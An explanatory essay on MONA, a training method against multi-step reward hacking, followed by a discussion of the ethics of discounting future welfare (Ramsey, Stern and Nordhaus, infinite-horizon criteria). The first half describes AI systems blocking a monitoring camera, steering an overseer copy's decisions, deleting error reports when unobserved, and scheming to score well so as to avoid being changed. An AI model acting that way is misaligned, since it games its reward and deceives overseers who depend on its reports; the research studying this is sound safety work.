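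The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but a system that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. The second box adds more reward than the extra steps can subtract, so a full-horizon optimiser blocks the camera. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, MONA did not block it. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew, and systems with noisier approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well. When blocking the camera took more boxes, a longer horizon was still safe.

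The clearest figures come from a version of Camera Dropbox that uses neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) found in the original researchers' data that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5 per cent and an intended-behaviour rate of 7.7 per cent. For MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. MONA also worked when training started from a policy that always hacked, so it does more than keep the system from discovering the hack.

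These tests support the mechanism but don't show how often it would matter in ordinary use. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a tiny grid. Farquhar and colleagues also tried repeated auctions, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to collude. It didn't, so they couldn't test whether MONA would prevent collusion.

### Where the approval comes from

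MONA no longer protects against reward hacking if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The system learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the rewarded decision, and hacking returned even though the horizon was still one step.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer approval based on what the overseer can foresee. In the safest version, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, the overseer asks how useful the action looks if the system carries on. Delegating the forecast to a prediction market would be riskier, because traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone why. If the overseer computes approval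 from the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

People can't score every step of a large training run, so a practical version would probably need a learned overseer. Heath trained two classifiers to predict intended and hacking behaviour, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run had no observed hacking, but its rate of intended behaviour was only 11.9 per cent. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most settings only once. The system may have avoided hacking only because it rarely accomplished anything, so this result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

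### Limits and costs of MONA

Hacks that need only one step remain possible. In the programming task, the system could still read the tests and write code that returns each expected answer. A chatbot that flatters a user in a single reply gets its reward immediately, so MONA doesn't discourage the flattery either. Designers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and use other methods against hacks within a single step.

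Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour disappears. A system can carry out the first half of a hack because that step happens to be highly rewarded, and then need only a short horizon to complete it. Lengthening the horizon doesn't always improve results either. Farquhar and colleagues give a problem where a one-step optimiser earns 91 and a two-step optimiser earns −91, because the two-step optimiser looks far enough ahead to see an attractive path but not the loss at its end.

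The main drawback of MONA is that it misses good strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move. A system trained with MONA can surpass the expert whose judgement supplies the approval, but it generally earns less of the measured reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for most systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable.

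A compromise is to optimise over M steps and add approval for what comes after. Rewards beyond the cut-off then get no direct weight, however large they are. A discount factor only shrinks later rewards gradually, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the delay. Under the compromise, rewards beyond the cut-off can still have some indirect influence, because they shape how the system acts at later steps, and that affects which actions are best now.

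### Damage within the horizon

A horizon limits how far ahead a system plans, but not how much it can do in that time. An agent that can run programs may start weeks of activity with one command. Greater ability also shortens the delay before power brings reward. In the fork example at γ = 0.9, cutting the delay k from 100 to 10 raises the share of reward functions that favour power from 50 to 64 per cent, and cutting it to 1 raises the share to 86 per cent. A γ that restrains today's system may therefore not restrain a faster successor.

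Farquhar and colleagues reply that the designer should make each step safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable damage by itself. They concede that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

### Later harm to other people

A short-sighted system may leave the spill record alone and still skip a repair that would prevent a large spill years later.

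Shortening the horizon of a well-meaning system can make it more dangerous at first, because the system gives up lasting value for quick results. It becomes easier to control only at much shorter horizons, where it is unable to plan. The horizon at which further shortening starts to help depends on what the system can do quickly, so a designer can't assume that every reduction in γ makes the system safer.

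MONA addresses this through an overseer, who can consider later harm when giving approval even though the optimiser doesn't. An overseer who understands the pump will mark down a skipped repair. This covers only the harms the overseer foresees, and the system has no incentive to look for others. The case for MONA is that unforeseen side effects of plans people understand are less dangerous than the effects of plans nobody understands. That seems plausible for deliberate deception, but less so for slow harms such as pollution, which people have often failed to foresee.

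### Penalties for harm discovered later

Developers may lengthen the horizon without changing γ. Suppose a coding agent learns to delete error reports in the first hour after its software goes live, because its reward depends on that hour. A month later users complain, and the developer labels the deletions as bad and trains the agent on those labels. Each action's score now depends on events a month afterwards, even if γ is still zero.

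A policy that never tampers with reports would do well in this training, but so would one that tampers only when nobody will find out within a month. The second policy has to plan further ahead than the original task required. Repeating the correction with longer delays could continue to remove only the tampering that people discover.

A developer can avoid this by penalising only what an overseer could have recognised as bad at the time, for example by reading the code and the agent's explanation of it. But running the code is a very good way to find out whether it works, so developers who won't train on results may fall behind those who will. Companies have a reason to fix the problem properly, since an agent that fakes its reports is bad for business, but a quick round of retraining may remove the visible failures just as well as a proper solution would.

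### Long-term goals from short training

Barak and Edelman write that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". This is true of the training objective but may not be true of the trained system. Language models learn a good deal about how events unfold over years by predicting the next word, so training on a short-term objective doesn't prevent long-term knowledge, and it is less clear whether it prevents long-term goals.

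A system might acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode. If it understands that the trainer would change it if it performed poorly, it has a reason to score well in every episode for the sake of that goal. The trainer then can't use its scores to distinguish it from a system that cares only about the current score. Selecting against tampering could even favour systems with long-term goals. If 95 of 100 candidate systems tamper whenever doing so benefits them in the short run, and five hold back because they have long-term plans, a developer who discards every system caught tampering keeps the five.

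The argument is speculative. It doesn't explain how the long-term goal arises, and training on short tasks doesn't directly reward having one. The likelihood of such goals probably depends on details of architecture and training that theory alone can't settle. Farquhar and colleagues accept the basic point, noting that a model whose developers have given it a stable "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA doesn't remove this source of long-term scheming, though it does remove another.

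### The pressure towards longer tasks

Farquhar and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers were training systems over longer horizons, which gives agents more opportunity to tamper with oversight and reach situations unfamiliar to people. Yang and colleagues reported that nearly all frameworks for training language models already set γ = 1.

Developers usually compare systems by their measured reward, which adds to this pressure. In the programming experiment, a developer who looked only at that reward would have chosen the system that wrote ten identical tests, although its code was worse. The researchers could see MONA's advantage only because they had a separate set of good tests. On long projects such as research or running a business, where multi-step hacking is also hardest to detect, a comparable check may take months or may not exist.

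Long tasks don't strictly require long optimisation horizons. An agent could work on a project for weeks while an overseer approves each step and training treats every step separately. This approach takes up the overseer's time and misses strategies that can be discovered only from results. A developer who expects competitors to train on final outcomes therefore has a commercial reason not to use it.

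## The ethics of discounting future value

A designer can shorten a system's horizon without believing that later harm matters less. Whether it does matter less is a moral question that economists and philosophers have debated since at least 1928, when the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. In this debate, "discounting" can mean two different things, which should be kept separate.

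### Discounting money and discounting welfare

An extra dollar in a hundred years may deserve less weight than an extra dollar today because the people who get it will be richer and need it less. Someone can accept this and still care about those people as much as about anyone alive now. *Pure time preference* goes further and gives their welfare itself less weight because it comes later.

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, shows how the two combine. The usual objective in economics is a total of everyone's welfare over time, with a weight for each date. A small investment raises this total only if its yearly return exceeds

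r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey formula, in which g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. At 1.3 per cent, average consumption of $20,000 today grows to about $73,000 in a century.

The elasticity η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η = 1, an extra dollar does a person with $73,000 about 27 per cent as much good as it does a person with $20,000. If η = 2, it does about 8 per cent as much. Greaves describes a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun for finding one's own η. One person has £100,000 and another has £20,000. A transfer takes £40,000 from the richer person but loses three-quarters of it on the way, so they end up with £60,000 and £30,000. Someone who considers this result neither better nor worse than the starting point has an η of about 1.2.

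The remaining term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference. At 0.1 per cent a year, welfare a century away keeps 90 per cent of its weight, and at 3 per cent it keeps 5 per cent.

With g = 1.3 per cent, η = 1 and δ = 0.1 per cent, r is 1.4 per cent, and a dollar in a century is worth about 25 cents now. Nearly all of that reduction comes from growth. If consumption instead shrank by 1 per cent a year, the same δ and η would make r negative, and a dollar in a century would be worth about $2.50 now. But the formula uses average consumption, so it can mislead when the people who would suffer are poorer than average for their time.

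### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that when a person lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Their argument rests almost entirely on impartiality. Curing a headache does the same good in any year if the sufferer and the circumstances are the same, so anyone who gives it less weight because of the date needs to justify doing so.

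There would have to be a strong reason to discount future deaths. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now, and at 3 per cent it counts as much as 2.6 million.

Ramsey was less strict in private. In an after-dinner talk to a Cambridge society, he said that the eventual death of everything has almost no present value at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey gave a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the 1928 paper. The two are compatible because people can care less about the distant future without thinking that a government should.

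The economist Tyler Cowen argues against discounting from the Pareto principle instead of impartiality. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that nobody else's life would change. Living later is better for Sarah and worse for nobody, so by the Pareto principle it is the better outcome. But if δ is 1 per cent, a life worth 81 that comes a century later counts for only 30, less than a life worth 80 now.

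Discounting also raises problems about the past. If the same formula covers earlier dates, a death 500 years ago was 145 times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If the discount applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their own choices. Greaves gives the example of Ben, who discounts his future enjoyment by 60 per cent a day but counts past and present enjoyment in full. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday, because he values them at 0.4 and 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. By Wednesday he thinks two would have been better. Greaves considers this milder than the reversals of a hyperbolic discounter, because Ben never tries to undo his plan partway through.

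### Excessive sacrifice

The most practical argument for a positive δ is that impartiality asks too much of people alive now. The future may hold a vast number of generations, and investment grows, so a small gain for each of them can outweigh almost any sacrifice today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) works this out for a simple economy in which capital always earns a return μ and technology never improves. The best share of income to save is

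s = (μ − δ) / (ημ)

With μ at 5 per cent, the values that three economists used in their work on climate change give:

| Economist | δ | η | Best saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| William Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

No country saves 98 per cent of its income, and a poor one could hardly survive doing so. Critics often object that utilitarianism requires the rich to give most of their money to the poor, but here it would require a poorer generation to give to later ones that will be richer anyway.

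That complaint depends on the value of η. If δ is zero, the best saving rate is 1/η, which is 50 per cent at η = 2 and 25 per cent at η = 4. A higher η reduces the sacrifice because later people are better off, whereas a higher δ reduces it even if they will be worse off. Values of η above 1 are plausible. Greaves cites estimates between 2 and 4 from the insurance people buy, and one of 1.97 from British tax policy in the 1970s, although later tax data gave 1.3 to 1.4. Allowing for technical progress lowers the best saving rate further.

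Discounting can also produce results that few people would accept. In a model where production needs an exhaustible resource, consumption under the best plan falls towards zero in the long run if δ is positive, but can grow indefinitely if δ is zero. Tjalling Koopmans concluded that nobody should fix δ before checking how it affects each generation in a plausible economy. This is sensible advice, but choosing δ to get acceptable results doesn't show that later people matter less.

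### Special obligations

Most people think they may put their own children ahead of strangers. If they are right, perhaps a generation may put itself and its children ahead of people in the distant future. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, trace this "agent-relative" view to David Hume and complain that Stern did not consider it. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers agree on a δ of zero partly because they have neglected agent-relative reasons.

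The philosopher Derek Parfit raised two objections to discounting based on partiality. The first is that partiality may excuse someone for helping a daughter before a stranger, but it doesn't excuse poisoning the stranger, so it gives no reason to discount grave harms. The second is that partiality levels off. People born in 500 years and in 1,000 years are equally strangers to anyone alive now, yet at 1 per cent a year the later group gets 1/145 of the weight of the earlier one. Mogensen answers both objections and defends a positive discount rate, δ. Even so, a constant δ fits badly with family feeling, which weakens over a few generations and then levels off.

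Parfit and Cowen also reply that being allowed to favour one's own children doesn't make other children's welfare less valuable. A theory can count all welfare equally and add a separate rule about how much sacrifice morality requires. Defenders of δ can answer that their formula is meant only to recommend policies, not to measure value, but then the low number it assigns to future deaths doesn't measure how bad those deaths are.

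### Respect for actual preferences

People discount the future, and on one view a democratic government should too. The economist Stephen Marglin treated it as an axiom that such a government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Arthur Pigou, writing three decades earlier, thought the state was also a trustee for the unborn.

The evidence about preferences has limited relevance. Someone who spends now and has less in old age is discounting their own later welfare, which doesn't show that they would accept the same discount on other people's lives. People not yet born can't vote or save, so elections and interest rates don't reflect what they want. Greaves adds, following Cowen, Parfit and the philosopher John Broome, that arguing for a lower discount rate contributes to democratic debate and doesn't override its outcome.

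### Nordhaus against Stern

The best-known dispute over the discount rate followed Stern's review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern used the figures in the worked example above, g = 1.3 per cent, η = 1 and δ = 0.1 per cent, and so discounted at 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus used about 5 per cent. Climate damage of $1 trillion a century from now is worth about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and $7.6 billion at Nordhaus's. Stern concluded that the world should cut emissions sharply and immediately, while Nordhaus concluded that it should cut them slowly at first and more later. Many commentators traced the disagreement almost entirely to the discount rate.

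Nordhaus argued that the discount rate is a fact about markets, where investments return around 6 per cent. Even if the true return were only 4 per cent, matching it with Stern's growth figure would require a δ of 2.7 per cent or an η of 3. Nordhaus also accused Stern of viewing the world like a colonial administrator. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, called the zero rate of time preference paternalistic.

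Nordhaus is right that returns on other investments matter. Suppose a project to cut emissions returns 3 per cent a year. If the money would otherwise be invested at a market return of 5 per cent, and the proceeds would reach the people whom climate change harms, those people would be better off without the project. If the money would otherwise pay for consumption today, the project only has to beat the 1.4 per cent that Stern gets from the Ramsey formula, and it does. Market returns also leave out damage to third parties, such as the harm from a profitable power station's emissions, so they are not the same as the return to society.

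This does not prove that Stern's rate was right. Weitzman was sceptical of so low a rate but stressed that economists are unsure which rate to use. That uncertainty is itself a reason to use lower rates for distant dates, as with the mixtures of discount rates discussed earlier. British guidance of 2003 already used 2 per cent for effects 126 to 200 years away and 1 per cent beyond that, so Stern's rate was less unusual for effects centuries away than for effects decades away. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) still treat markets and ethics as the two dominant approaches to choosing the rate.

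### The chance of extinction

Stern accepted the ethical case for a zero rate of pure time preference. His 0.1 per cent represents a yearly chance of one in a thousand that something unrelated to climate change would wipe out humanity. Sidgwick had already allowed discounting for this kind of uncertainty, since happiness that may never exist is worth less in expectation. Stern's rate applies the constant-hazard reading of γ to the whole species, and it implies that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a millennium.

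Discounting for the risk of extinction avoids several objections to pure time preference. It doesn't make past deaths worse than present ones, because the past has already happened, and it gives a death in 500 years full weight if the victim is certain to exist. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* makes a broader version of this argument, defending a positive rate because events outside the planner's model may make the predicted outcome irrelevant. Parfit and Broome object that planners should then discount for improbability, not for time. Later outcomes are often less probable, but a leak from a nuclear waste store may become more likely over the centuries.

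The chance of extinction is also not constant when present choices can change it. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent forever, so that humanity can expect about another 1,000 years. A policy that halved the risk for the next century only would raise the chance of surviving the century from 90.5 to 95.1 per cent and add about 49 years to the expected future. A fixed δ, like the fixed γ in the earlier example of careful and reckless operation, would count none of those years.

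The risk after the century matters even more. If it will then fall to 0.001 per cent a year, surviving the century gives an expected 100,000 more years, and the same policy adds about 4,600 expected years. A planner therefore can't judge a reduction in risk today without a view about risk in the distant future, for which there is very little evidence.

### Equal treatment in an infinite future

If the future has no end, undiscounted totals can be infinite, as the pump's were, and then they can't be used to rank options. Replying that the human race will certainly die out some day doesn't fully solve this problem, because nobody knows the date, and a planner who picks a final year still has to decide what to leave behind in case the world continues.

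Suppose the planner drops totals and just asks for a ranking that treats all generations equally and respects improvements. Compare the welfare of successive generations in these two streams:

- X: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- Y: 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Y is the same as X except that the first generation is better off, so Y should rank higher. But Y is also a rearrangement of X. The first 1 in X moves to the front, each later 1 moves to the place the previous 1 left, and each 0 moves two places later, so each entry of X appears exactly once in Y. If the order of the generations doesn't matter, the two streams are equally good, which contradicts ranking Y higher.

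The planner could weaken equal treatment to cover only rearrangements of finitely many generations. Those rearrangements can't turn X into Y, so the contradiction disappears. But Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed in the 1960s that the planner still has to discount if the ranking must also be *continuous*, meaning roughly that nearly identical streams have nearly identical values.

To see why, suppose the first generation in stream P has welfare 0. Infinitely many groups of generations follow, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the members of group n have welfare 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Stream Q is the same except that the first generation has welfare 1. We can rearrange P by giving the first generation the top welfare in group 100. Each member of that group then gets the welfare of the member just below, and the lowest member gets the first generation's 0. This rearranges only 102 generations,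 so the result is exactly as good as P. It differs from Q only in that 100 generations have 0.01 less each.

With group 1,000, the shortfall is only 0.001 each. Streams exactly as good as P therefore come arbitrarily close to Q, so by continuity P and Q must be equally good, even though Q is an improvement.

The weak point is this form of continuity, which depends only on the largest single loss and not on how many people bear it, even though the 100 losses of 0.01 add up to the first generation's whole gain. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can treat generations equally and respect every improvement if the form of continuity is less demanding. Later results limit the use of such a ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no formula can represent it by giving each stream a number. William Zame and Luc Lauwers proved that nobody can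 describe one explicitly.

These theorems only weakly support the discount rates governments use. Greaves reports Partha Dasgupta's point that any positive δ, however small, is enough to avoid them. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year would do, and it would not change any decision about the next billion years.

### The overtaking criterion

Ramsey tried to avoid infinite totals by adding up how far each generation falls short of "Bliss", the upper limit of welfare. This works only if welfare approaches Bliss fast enough. In 1965 Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing running totals instead. One stream of welfare is at least as good as another by this *overtaking criterion* if, from some date onwards, its running total is never lower.

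The criterion ranks Y above X, because Y's running total is always 1 higher. It can't rank every pair, however:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in stream A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Welfare in stream B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Running total, A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Running total, B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the pattern continues, the lead changes with every generation and neither stream overtakes the other for good.

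The criterion also slightly favours early benefits, as Blackwell optimality does. It ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, although swapping neighbouring generations turns one stream into the other.

Sometimes there is no best plan. In an example by the mathematician David Gale, infinitely many generations share one cake that never spoils or grows. Each extra slice adds less welfare than the one before, so moving a little cake from a generation with more to one with less always improves the plan. Only an equal split can't be improved this way, but it gives every generation nothing, which is the worst possible plan.

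### Chichilnisky's criterion

In 1996 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise. The ranking should not depend only on what happens before some date, which would be a dictatorship of the present, nor only on what happens in the endless long run, which would be a dictatorship of the future. For streams that settle down to a steady level, one criterion that meets both conditions is

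W = θ(1 − γ) Σ γ^t u_t + (1 − θ) u_∞

where u_t is the welfare of generation t, u_∞ is the level at which welfare settles, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that divides the weight between the two parts.

Suppose one plan gives each of the first 50 generations a welfare of 10 and everyone afterwards 0, while a second plan gives every generation 6. With γ = 0.9, the discounted part is 9.95 for the first plan and 6 for the second, so discounting alone favours the first plan even though welfare falls to 0 after 50 generations. The long-run part is 0 for the first plan and 6 for the second. Weighting the two parts equally (θ = 0.5) gives totals of 4.97 and 6, so the second plan scores higher.

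The criterion protects the long run as a whole but no particular generation in it. A disaster that strikes only generation 100 has no effect on u_∞, and its discounted weight is about 0.00003 times what it would be if it struck the first generation. The compromise therefore does not treat generations equally, even though equal treatment motivated the search.

It can also reward endless delay, as minimising discounted cost did when the only other requirement was to reach a target eventually. Suppose a community can restore a forest once, at a cost of 20 to the generation that does the work, and every later generation gains 1. At γ = 0.9, those gains total only 9 when discounted to the time of the work, so putting it off always improves the discounted part. The long-run part stays the same as long as some generation eventually does the work.
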